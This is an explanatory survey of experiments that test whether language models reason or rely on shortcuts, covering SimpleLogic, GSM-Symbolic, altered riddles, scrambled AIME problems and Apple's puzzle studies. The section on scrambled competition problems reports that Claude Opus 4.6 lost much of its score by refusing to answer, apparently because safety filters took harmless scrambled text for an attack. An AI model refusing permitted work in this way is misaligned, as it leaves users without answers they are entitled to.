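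They then wrote two generators to produce training problems. More than 99.99% of all possible problems have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so drawing evenly from them would yield almost no smaller ones. One generator, Rule-Priority, chooses how many adjectives, facts and rules there will be, fills them in at random and then works out the answer. The other, Label-Priority, first marks each adjective as true or false and then draws facts and rules that agree with the marks. Either generator can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, so a model that had learned to apply rules should do equally well on problems from both.

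BERT did not. Zhang and colleagues trained one copy on each sample and tested both copies on both samples. They generated 80,000 problems for each number of steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
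| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on a mixture of the two samples didn't fix this. BERT reached 95.6% on six-step problems from the mixture, but only 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues adjusted Label-Priority so that its problems tended to have more alternative proofs.

Their explanation starts from the fact that adding a rule to a deduction problem can create a proof of the query but never remove one. Problems with more rules are therefore more likely to have the answer "true".

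A miniature version makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose there are only three adjectives, happy, kind and calm. Alice is happy, and the query is whether she is calm. If every rule has a single condition, there are six possible rules, such as "if happy, then kind". Alice is calm if the problem contains the direct rule "if happy, then calm", or if it contains both "if happy, then kind" and "if kind, then calm". A generator that picks two of the six rules has 15 pairs to choose from. Five pairs contain the direct rule and one more contains the two-step route, so the answer is "true" in 6 cases out of 15. The other numbers of rules work the same way:

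| Rules in the problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible sets of rules | 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 6 |
| Sets that make the answer "true" | 1 | 6 | 13 | 13 | 6 |
| Share "true" | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% |

A program could count the rules without reading them, and answer "true" if there are three or more and "false" otherwise. It would be right 79% of the time if all five sizes were equally common.

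A different generator could toss a coin for the answer, choose a number of rules from one to four, and then pick a set of that many rules that gives the chosen answer. Half the problems of every size would be "true", so the counting program's accuracy would drop to 50%, even though the original generator could have produced every one of these problems.

In the Rule-Priority sample, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80 rules. The number of rules also predicts the answer in the Label-Priority sample, but in a different way, so what BERT learns from one sample misleads it on the other.

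To test whether BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues removed it. They generated 5.6 million Rule-Priority problems and discarded most of them, keeping a sample in which about half the answers were "true" at each number of rules up to 80. The BERT they had trained on ordinary Rule-Priority problems scored 88.3% on the six-step problems in this balanced sample, down from 95.5%. A new copy trained on the balanced sample scored 68.1% on six-step Label-Priority problems, compared with 57.3% for the old copy.

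This is good evidence that BERT relied on the number of rules, but removing the cue closed only part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to other statistical features and combinations of them. Among Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "true". The share rises to 97.5% if the average length of the facts and rules also falls within a narrow range, and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules. Balancing the answers for that last combination alone would require generating at least 55.6 times as many problems as the sample needs, so they think removing every such feature is infeasible.

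They show that these features predict the answer, but not that BERT used each of them. Statistical features also don't easily explain every result in the table. The copy trained on Rule-Priority got 99.3% of two-step Label-Priority problems right, which seems high for crude cues alone. It may have learned something close to the correct procedure for short proofs and relied on cues for long ones.

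Zhang and colleagues say that their conclusion extends to other neural models, though BERT is the only one they trained. The risk of learning shortcuts is greatest when a model is trained on hundreds of thousands of problems from one generator and then tested on more from the same generator. A general language model that first sees SimpleLogic in a prompt hasn't had the chance to learn one sample's statistics in such detail, but it might still associate more rules with the answer "true".

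Whether a task requires inference depends on the sample of problems used to test it. Only a method that agrees with the rules of logic answers every possible SimpleLogic problem correctly. But researchers measure scores on a sample, where a model can come very close to a perfect score by other methods.

### When a shortcut is a good method

Counting rules is no substitute for applying them, but other shortcuts are much closer to the intended method. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) found this with an arithmetic task in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. A typical problem reads: a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, what is c? The numbers wrap around after 22, as the hours on a clock do after 12, so there are 23 possible answers. Lin and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-type transformer from scratch to give the answer immediately, on problems of up to five steps.

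When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the network answered every test problem of up to five steps correctly. It also got 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems right, lengths it had never trained on.

The researchers then looked inside the network with activation patching. This method replaces some of a network's activations with those from a run on an altered problem and measures how much the output changes. They altered the numbers in the first two equations. If this changed the value of b, the replacement still had an effect in the later steps. If the new numbers gave the same b, the effect faded after the second equation. The later steps therefore seem to depend on b itself and not on the numbers that produced it. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues stopped each token from drawing on anything before the current equation, and the network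 lost its ability completely. These results fit a network that works out one value after another, so the conclusion of the simple argument seems to be true here, although the evidence for it comes mostly from inside the network and not from its perfect score.

Lin and colleagues next trained a network on the same problems with the equations in varied order. It solved only about 40% of five-step problems, and its accuracy depended on how many times a variable was subtracted from a number. With the equations in their original order, it solved 92% of problems with no such subtraction, 20% of those with one and 4% of those with two, which is no better than guessing.

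The researchers propose that the network adds up the numbers with the signs in front of them. In the example, this gives the right answer, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, whatever the order of the equations and without finding a or b. But if the second equation is b = 3 − a, then c = 4 + 3 − 6 − 2. The signs of the 6 and the 2 have to flip, and nothing next to those numbers indicates this. Patching on a larger, pretrained GPT-2 network supported the explanation. Only the activations at the numbers and at the end of the problem affected the answer, unless the problem subtracted a variable, in which case the activations at the variable's name did too.

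GPT-4o showed the same weakness when Lin and colleagues told it to answer without writing steps. It solved nearly all three-step problems with no subtracted variables, but only about 30% of those with two. It also did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. This suggests that it doesn't work through the steps, since nine steps should be harder than three.

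The explanation doesn't fit every result. When the equations were in order, the larger pretrained network solved 97% of five-step problems with three subtracted variables, and its score fell to 5% only when all four possible variables were subtracted. Adding up numbers with their printed signs can't produce a score of 97%. Lin and colleagues treat this as a milder form of the same failure, but the network must have handled most of the subtractions some other way.

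Adding the signed numbers without calculating a and b is also good algebra when it works. It counts as a shortcut because the task's designers wanted those values calculated, and it is a flaw because it fails on other problems from the same task. Lin and colleagues use the word "shortcut" more broadly. They say the network trained on ordered equations also relies on one, even though it computes every intermediate value, because the value it needs is always the one it has just computed and it never has to keep track of names.

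The designer's intention matters even more when the model has to discover the rule itself. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced a set of such puzzles to test whether people and AI systems understand abstract concepts.

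Suppose the intended rule is "keep the largest shape". If the largest shape is the only blue one in every grid, then "keep the blue shape" also produces the right grid. Someone who sees only the finished grid can't tell which rule the solver used.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute gave ConceptARC puzzles to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to produce the answer grid and describe its rule in words. The researchers sorted the descriptions by hand and found that some correct grids came with rules other than the intended one. A test that checked only the grids would have counted these answers as successful uses of the concept behind the puzzle.

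The finding depends on the models' descriptions reflecting how they produced their grids. The researchers trusted the descriptions because the stated rule almost always matched the model's grid, even when the grid was wrong. This rules out descriptions unrelated to the answer, but a model could also produce a grid in some other way and then write a rule that fits it.

An unintended rule here also differs from a shortcut in SimpleLogic. Counting the rules in a SimpleLogic problem gives logically wrong answers as soon as the sample changes. "Keep the blue shape" fits everything the solver has seen, and no law of logic favours "keep the largest shape" over it. The two rules would give different answers on a new grid in which the largest shape is red, but "keep the largest shape" would be right only because the designer chose it. The unintended rule shows that the model doesn't generalise as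 the designer, and probably most people, would expect, but not that it drew no inference from the examples.

### Which answer counts as correct

Whether a model counts as solving a task also depends on the answer key, and even in deduction the key involves a choice. In SimpleLogic, "false" only means that the query doesn't follow. If a problem states only that Alice is happy, SimpleLogic's answer to "is Alice calm?" is "false", whereas most people would say they don't know.

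In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested models on cases where textbook logic and everyday judgement disagree. They used ten patterns of inference with 20 problems each, and labelled every pattern by both standards. The examples in this table follow four of their patterns.

| Inference | Acceptable in everyday reasoning | Valid in textbook logic |
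|---|---|---|
| If the shop is open, the lights are on. The shop is open. So the lights are on. | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in Spain. So if Paris is in Spain, cats can fly. | No | Yes |
| You may take the bus or the tram. So you may take the bus. | Yes | No |
| The soup is hot. So the soup is hot and salty. | No | No |

The inference about Paris is valid because textbook logic treats "if A, then B" as "either A is false or B is true", so the whole statement is true whenever A is false. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and several have built alternative systems in which A must be relevant to B. The inference about the bus is invalid in textbook logic because being allowed to do one of two things doesn't guarantee that a particular one of them is allowed.

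The reasoning models, which included OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a "thinking" version of Qwen3, were nearly perfect where the two standards agree and tended to follow textbook logic where they differ. On vacuous truth, their agreement with everyday judgement was close to 0%. Ordinary models that Ozeki and colleagues told to think step by step were often closer to everyday judgement, even when they came from the same base model as a reasoning model.

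The question about Paris was whether one statement follows from another. By the textbook standard it does, so the answer was not a failure of reasoning. Ozeki and colleagues got a more informative result when they told the models which standard to use. On the problems where the standards conflict, they took the share of answers that agreed with the textbook and subtracted the share that agreed with everyday judgement. A score of 1 means always following the textbook, and −1 means always following everyday judgement. When told to use strict formal logic, most models scored close to 1. When told to answer with what people would naturally infer, no model scored below about −0.65, and the two gpt-oss models stayed near zero.

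So the models could follow the textbook on request but only partly follow everyday judgement. But nobody has checked the everyday labels against the judgements of many people, which weakens the comparison. Ozeki and colleagues took the labels from discussions in logic, philosophy and linguistics, had Gemini 3 Flash write most of the problems, and asked people with training in logic to choose the best ones. If ordinary people disagree about some of the problems, a score of −1 isn't the right target.

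The wumpus problems avoid this difficulty because modus ponens is valid by both standards. But an experimenter who adds "or", "may" or "might" to a generator has to decide which standard to mark by, because the same model output may pass by one and fail by the other.

### Testing a whole family of problems

Jiang and Zhai try to repair the simple argument by asking more of the model than a good score on a sample. They call the method competence-based evaluation. It starts from a rule, such as the one for putting things in order: if Amy is in front of Bob and Bob is in front of Carl, then Amy is in front of Carl. The same rule governs lines of any length and every way of describing them. A model that has mastered the rule should therefore be right across this whole family of problems. If $C_0, C_1, \ldots, C_K$ are 1 when the model answers a problem correctly in each of its equivalent wordings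 and 0 when it doesn't, the requirement is

$$C_0 = C_1 = \cdots = C_K = 1$$

for every problem in the family. A shortcut that depends on one generator's habits or one way of phrasing things should break down somewhere. Since no experiment can cover an unlimited family, Jiang and Zhai claim only that a failure shows that the model doesn't meet the requirement. A success supports nothing beyond the range they tested.

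In their main experiment, each problem describes a line of between 4 and 1,024 people. It has one sentence for each pair of neighbours, in shuffled order, and the question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Each problem also has a second wording, which replaces some sentences like "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffles all the sentences again.

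Models that answered immediately did well on short lines and badly on long ones. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 averaged 73% over the two wordings, but it answered both correctly in only 57% of the pairs and only one correctly in almost a third. The 73% average therefore overstates how often it could handle a problem regardless of wording.

Written reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the original wording from 77.1% with no reasoning to 99.9% at its highest reasoning setting, across all problems with up to 1,024 people. At that setting it also gave the same answer to both wordings 99.4% of the time. With 2,048 people, however, its accuracy was 94% on the original wording and 65% on the other. Jiang and Zhai changed how they reworded the longest problems, so the length of the line may not be the only cause.

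They also tried to teach the same skill to a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. After training on worked answers, the model scored 100% on the relations in the training data, such as order of arrival, but its score on "in front of" stayed at about 56%. BERT's success on SimpleLogic problems sampled the same way as its training data was similar. Reinforcement learning on a different set of relations transferred better, raising the score on "in front of" to 81%, though the model still gave unstable answers on long lines.

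The method fixes one weakness of the simple argument by making explicit what solving the task would involve, but it doesn't establish the premise that only a series of inferences can solve it. Jiang and Zhai themselves point out a shortcut in the ordering task. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them has only one neighbour. If a problem asks whether Amy is in front of Dan, a model can look for the only sentence that mentions Amy. If that sentence puts her in front of someone, she must be first in line and the answer is yes. This works however long the line is, so GPT-5.4's near-perfect score doesn't prove that it can follow a chain of a thousand comparisons. Asking about two people in the middle of the line would remove this particular shortcut.

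The failures are also difficult to interpret. Since one sentence is enough, a model that fails on a long line may have trouble with finding that sentence or with the word "behind", rather than with combining inferences. Jiang and Zhai borrow the word "competence" from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it. His distinction allows for people who know their language but still stumble over long sentences, while the requirement that every answer be right leaves no room for such mistakes. Most people would make mistakes with 1,023 shuffled sentences about who is standing in front of whom, even though they know what "in front of" means.

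## Stable answers when the wording changes

Renaming the creatures in the wumpus problem, shuffling the sentences, or adding one about Max's hat doesn't change what follows from the rules. A system that works from the rules should give the same answer after any of these changes. Researchers call this property invariance, and many treat a lack of it as evidence that a model only matches patterns. For example, the BERT models trained on SimpleLogic relied partly on the number of rules, so adding irrelevant rules to a problem could have changed their answers.

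### A formula for stability

Højer, who would rather not use the word "reasoning" for language models at all, defines approximate invariance with a formula. Let $x$ be the text of a problem and $t$ a change that preserves its logic, so that $t(x)$ is the altered text. $T$ is the whole set of such changes. The model is $\kappa_\theta$, a function that turns a text into probabilities for the next token, and $\theta$ stands for its trained weights. The model is approximately invariant if

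$$V_T\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon_T \quad \text{for every } t \in T$$

The dots stand for all possible next tokens. $V_T$ is the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. $\epsilon_T$ is the limit on this distance. The larger it has to be for a model, the more sensitive that model is to changes that shouldn't matter.

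Suppose a model has to answer the three-step wumpus problem with one word, and then answers it again after someone has replaced "wumpus" with "blicket" throughout. The probabilities here are invented:

| Next token | Original | Renamed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| "no" | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| anything else | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The differences add up to 0.40, so the distance is 0.20. The most probable answer is "yes" both times, so a test that only counts right answers would miss the change. But if "yes" falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and "no" rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the answer flips even though the distance is only 0.02.

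A model that answers "yes" to everything has a distance of zero, so reasoning must require more than invariance. Højer adds a second condition for each rule of logic $r$, such as modus ponens. Whenever $y$ follows from $x$ by that rule, the model must give $y$ a probability of at least $1 - \delta_r$, where $\delta_r$ measures how imperfectly the model follows the rule. The model that always answers "yes" fails this condition on every problem whose answer is "no".

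The formula is harder to apply to a model that writes out its steps. After the renaming, a correct chain of thought has to mention blickets, so some of its tokens should change. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by comparing only the final answers.

### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

The best-known experiment of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by a group mostly at Apple. They turned 100 of the school-level word problems in GSM8K into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers and conditions on how the blanks could be filled, such as that a division must leave no remainder. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 new problems that needed the same steps as the originals.

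Another version, called GSM-NoOp, adds a clause to each problem that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

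The table gives the percentage of right answers for seven of the 25 models. All of them worked step by step after seeing eight solved examples.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 10.1 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
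| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models couldn't do genuine logical reasoning and were imitating solution steps from their training data. They also suspected contamination, because 21 of the 25 models did better on the original problems than on a typical set of new ones.

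The small drops in the middle column are weak evidence for this. Each original score comes from only 100 problems, and a model that scored 87 could easily have scored 84 or 90 on a different 100. The paper's significance test treated the original scores as exact. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors objected in 2025 that a test should allow for chance in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues report this objection and concede that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, which they don't share.

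Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, all with freely available weights. Their analysis accounted for some templates being harder than others and for the 50 versions of each problem not being independent. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, even before correcting for the 20 tests.

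They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had played down. Once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Larger numbers could also help explain why so many models did worse on the new problems. All the models faced the same originals, so anything that made those easier would have raised every model's score on them.

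A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, so this doesn't show that the other 12 models were stable. Długosz and colleagues also left out the problems with irrelevant clauses, where the effects are far too large to be chance. GPT-4o lost about 32 points on these problems. Seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause helped a few weaker models a lot, but some models still did badly.

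Not every added clause was clearly irrelevant. In one problem, the question is how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation doesn't affect the intended answer, but a reader could reasonably take the question to be about what is left. Schoolchildren also learn that the details in a word problem are there for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the results of a pupil who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary so much when only the names changed, but they didn't test any pupils.

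### Riddles without the trick

A test can also keep the wording almost the same but change the right answer. A model that follows the content should then change its answer. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and altered a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday comes after Sunday.

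Nine models answered every item ten times. The researchers also brought 100 adults to Princeton University, where each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones on paper.

| | Genuine riddles, % right | Altered riddles, % right |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |

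The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of the cases where they got an altered riddle wrong. To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the genuine version and the less likely it was to solve the altered one.

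This is good evidence that memorized riddles interfere with new ones. But Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude and still solved 86% of the altered versions, so a model can memorize a riddle without repeating its answer when the riddle changes.

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, while the models had probably seen many of them in training. The people also had unlimited time, whereas the models answered without their extended reasoning modes. And some of the altered riddles are so odd that anyone who hears them might suspect a joke. One asks what you call a fly with wings, and the expected answer is "a fly".

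### Scrambled competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models than GSM-Symbolic did, on much harder mathematics. It took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, and altered the text in 13 ways without changing the numbers or the logic. Some changes were mild, such as putting "not not" in front of adjectives. Others reversed the letters in every word, mixed two problems letter by letter, or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. When a change needed decoding, the prompt explained the rule and told the model to recover the original problem before solving it.

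GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. Two smaller open-weight models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%.

All the models did fairly well when the changes only replaced or added words. The open models did worst when the changes scattered the letters, which breaks words into unfamiliar tokens. Gemini also had trouble with some grids. It solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was the same, so the difference must come from the decoding or the space it used up.

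The experiment cut answers off at about 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems. Golikov and colleagues see such failures as a sign that the models' reasoning is fragile, but the failures could equally show that the models can't recover the question. A separate experiment gave the models several ordinary problems in a row, which required no decoding, but it tested the effect of length. The researchers also call the decoding trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they didn't test anyone.

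GPT-5.4 was very stable on the AIME problems, where it used its highest reasoning setting, but it got more than half of the altered riddles wrong when it worked without extended reasoning. The tasks differ too much to attribute this gap to the reasoning setting alone, but Jiang and Zhai saw a similar improvement in the same model when they raised its reasoning setting on a single task.

### People change their answers too

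Psychologists have known for decades that the content of a problem affects how well people reason, so if reasoning requires stable answers, people often don't reason. In a task Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. People must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most get it wrong because they don't think of turning over the odd number. But most get it right when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, although the logic is the same. Similarly, some people who can state the rule for even numbers still call 798 odd.

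Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, support this objection with new data. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday stories with a missing word and two possible completions. People chose the right one 71% of the time. Gemma-4-12b, the model that resembled them most, was right 61% of the time and made more errors on largely the same kinds of story. Across the story categories, its results correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89.

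In a second set of stories, only one object changed. In one version, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and people choose whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder" because the coffee isn't on the stove, and 79% of people chose it. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% chose "colder". Carelessness doesn't explain such errors well, because in a follow-up to the main experiment, people who saw a question again after getting it wrong tended to make the same mistake.

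Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models for the source of the resemblance. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which each carry out their own attention operation. Some heads affected the answer more when an irrelevant object changed, such as a painting becoming a mountain, and others when the relation changed, such as north becoming south. Switching off the object-sensitive heads made Gemma's answers lose their resemblance to people's much faster than switching off the relation-sensitive heads or heads picked at random. The researchers conclude that pattern matching makes the models respond in a human-like way, and that people also rely on it heavily in everyday reasoning.

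There is strong evidence that people's answers depend on content, but much weaker evidence that people and models share a mechanism, because the researchers could switch off parts of the models but not of the people. Two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons, particularly when one learned from text that the other wrote. The attention-head result is also partly expected, because if people's accuracy varies with the objects in the stories, removing the heads that respond to objects should make a model's answers less like people's, however people reason. The more accurate models, such as DeepSeek-R1 at 90%, resembled people less, so human-like errors aren't necessary for doing well.

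The stew example also raises a doubt about what counts as irrelevant. Stew usually sits on a stove, so a reader who learns that Ali has turned the stove on may assume she is heating the stew. When over 99% of people give the same "wrong" answer, they have probably all understood the story the same way. In everyday problems, the choice of noun changes what is likely to be true, and a good reasoner should account for that. Invariance is a fair requirement only where the content carries no information, as with an invented word like "wumpus".

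That limits the objection but doesn't remove it, since nothing about the number 798 justifies calling it odd. One could reply by making the requirement a matter of degree, as Højer's $\epsilon_T$ does, and setting the limit by testing people on the same problems under the same conditions. One could also reply that people can notice such a mistake when they stop to think, as Studdiford and Lupyan themselves point out. On either reply, a single unstable answer shows only that something went wrong on that occasion, not an inability to reason.

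### Misreading, memory and faulty inference

When a model says that Oliver has 185 kiwis, it may have taken the clause about the small ones to mean that they don't count. It may have followed a routine from training, in which a number after "but" is one to subtract. Or it may have understood the problem and made a bad inference. Only the last is a failure of reasoning in the narrow sense, and a score can't tell them apart. Each cause predicts something different, however:

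| Cause | What to expect | Test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The error disappears when the wording is plain | The model restates the problem, a program checks the restatement, and the model solves the checked version in a new conversation |
| Memorized answer | The wrong answer fits the original problem | Alter a famous problem so that its answer changes, and compare it with an equally hard problem that has no famous original |
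| Faulty inference | The error remains in a new, plainly worded problem | Check each written step against the rules |

The test for misreading would be easy to add to the AIME experiment, because a program can undo each of the 13 changes and compare the result with the model's restatement. The riddle experiment comes closest to the test for memory. It uses altered versions of famous problems, with checks for which originals each model has memorized and whether its wrong answers come from applying the original trick.

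Długosz and colleagues tried to separate possible causes of the models' errors by changing how the models had to write their solutions. Microsoft's phi-2 did worse on the new GSM-Symbolic problems when it worked in ordinary language, but not when it wrote a short program and a computer did the sums. This suggests that it set the problems up correctly but made arithmetic mistakes. Google's gemma-2b stopped doing worse when it had to list the given quantities under a heading first, so it may have had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. The researchers attributed two other models' difficulties to learned patterns, but only because they had found no other explanation. They present all of these explanations as hypotheses. Llama-3-8B often left its answer blank in the new formats, so changing the format can itself cause failures.

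None of this fully explains why a model answers 185 to the kiwi problem. The numbers were new, so it can't have memorized the answer, but it could still be following a memorized routine of subtracting. A better test would vary the clause. If Oliver ate five of Sunday's kiwis, he has 185 left, but if five of them had stickers on, he still has 190. A model that understands the clause will subtract only in the first case, while one that follows a routine will subtract in both.

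## Correct answers on longer and harder instances

Many researchers judge whether a language model has learned the procedure for a task, rather than just examples of it, by whether it also succeeds on instances larger than those it has seen. Similarly, a person who learned long multiplication on three-digit numbers can also multiply five-digit ones, which someone who has only memorized a table of products can't do.

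In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues used multiplication, among other tasks, to argue that transformers fail by this standard. Part of their argument was that small errors accumulate as the number of steps grows, so a model is bound to fail on a long enough problem. Researchers can only be sure which lengths were in a model's training data if they train it themselves. With commercial models, they usually increase the problem size step by step and note where accuracy drops.

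### Apple's four puzzles

The most disputed experiment of this kind comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) published *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025 and revised it in November, after critics had found a serious mistake in it. In the revised version, they used four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ |
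| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Row $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange two stacks of blocks into one stack in a given order | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

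"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly tested two reasoning models that show their chains of thought, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. It compared them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode off and with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write a long chain of thought first. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model answered 25 times at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program replayed the moves and failed any answer that contained an illegal one, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

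On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, both kinds scored close to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues call a collapse. With its thinking mode on, Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but almost never with eight, which takes 255.

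The reasoning models' chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, then began to shorten near the point of collapse, even though the models were mostly far below their token limits. The drop was most pronounced in o3-mini and milder in Claude.

Shojaee and colleagues then extracted the solutions that Claude tried in its chains of thought. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and went on to try wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it usually found the right solution late, after several wrong ones. On the largest puzzles, it never found the right solution.

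In another test, Shojaee and colleagues included a solution method in the prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi, this was the standard recursive procedure. To move $n$ disks, first move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, then move the largest disk, then move the other $n-1$ on top of it. Following these steps should take much less work than discovering them, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers conclude that reasoning models have trouble with exact computation and don't develop problem-solving abilities that generalise to larger puzzles.

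### Output limits and tedious lists

A full answer to the ten-disk puzzle is a list of 1,023 moves, and critics suspected that the models had run out of space or stopped listing moves early. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, which would leave room for 12 or 13 disks within a 64,000-token limit. But most of the models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, where the list takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the limit itself can't explain this. Shojaee and colleagues still dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised version of their paper.

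In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) got around the limit by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each prompt from the position the previous answer had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without progress. The researchers ran each size only ten times. The model still had to get every move right, so the experiment rules out a lack of space as the cause, but not a build-up of small errors.

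Another explanation is that models have learned the method but don't write out all the moves because the list is so long. Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, tried some of Apple's prompts on DeepSeek-R1. With ten disks, the model correctly worked out that the solution takes 1,023 moves, wrote that generating them all manually was impossible, and looked for a shortcut. Goedecke argues that beyond eight or nine disks, the experiment tests whether a model can find a way to avoid working through the sequence, rather than whether it can work through it. This would also explain why the chains of thought get shorter.

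Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which has 32,767 moves. Lawsen reports very high accuracy but ran too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models have probably seen such programs in their training data, so writing one doesn't show that a model can follow the steps. A correct program is good evidence that a model can state the method, but that was never really in doubt for such a famous puzzle.

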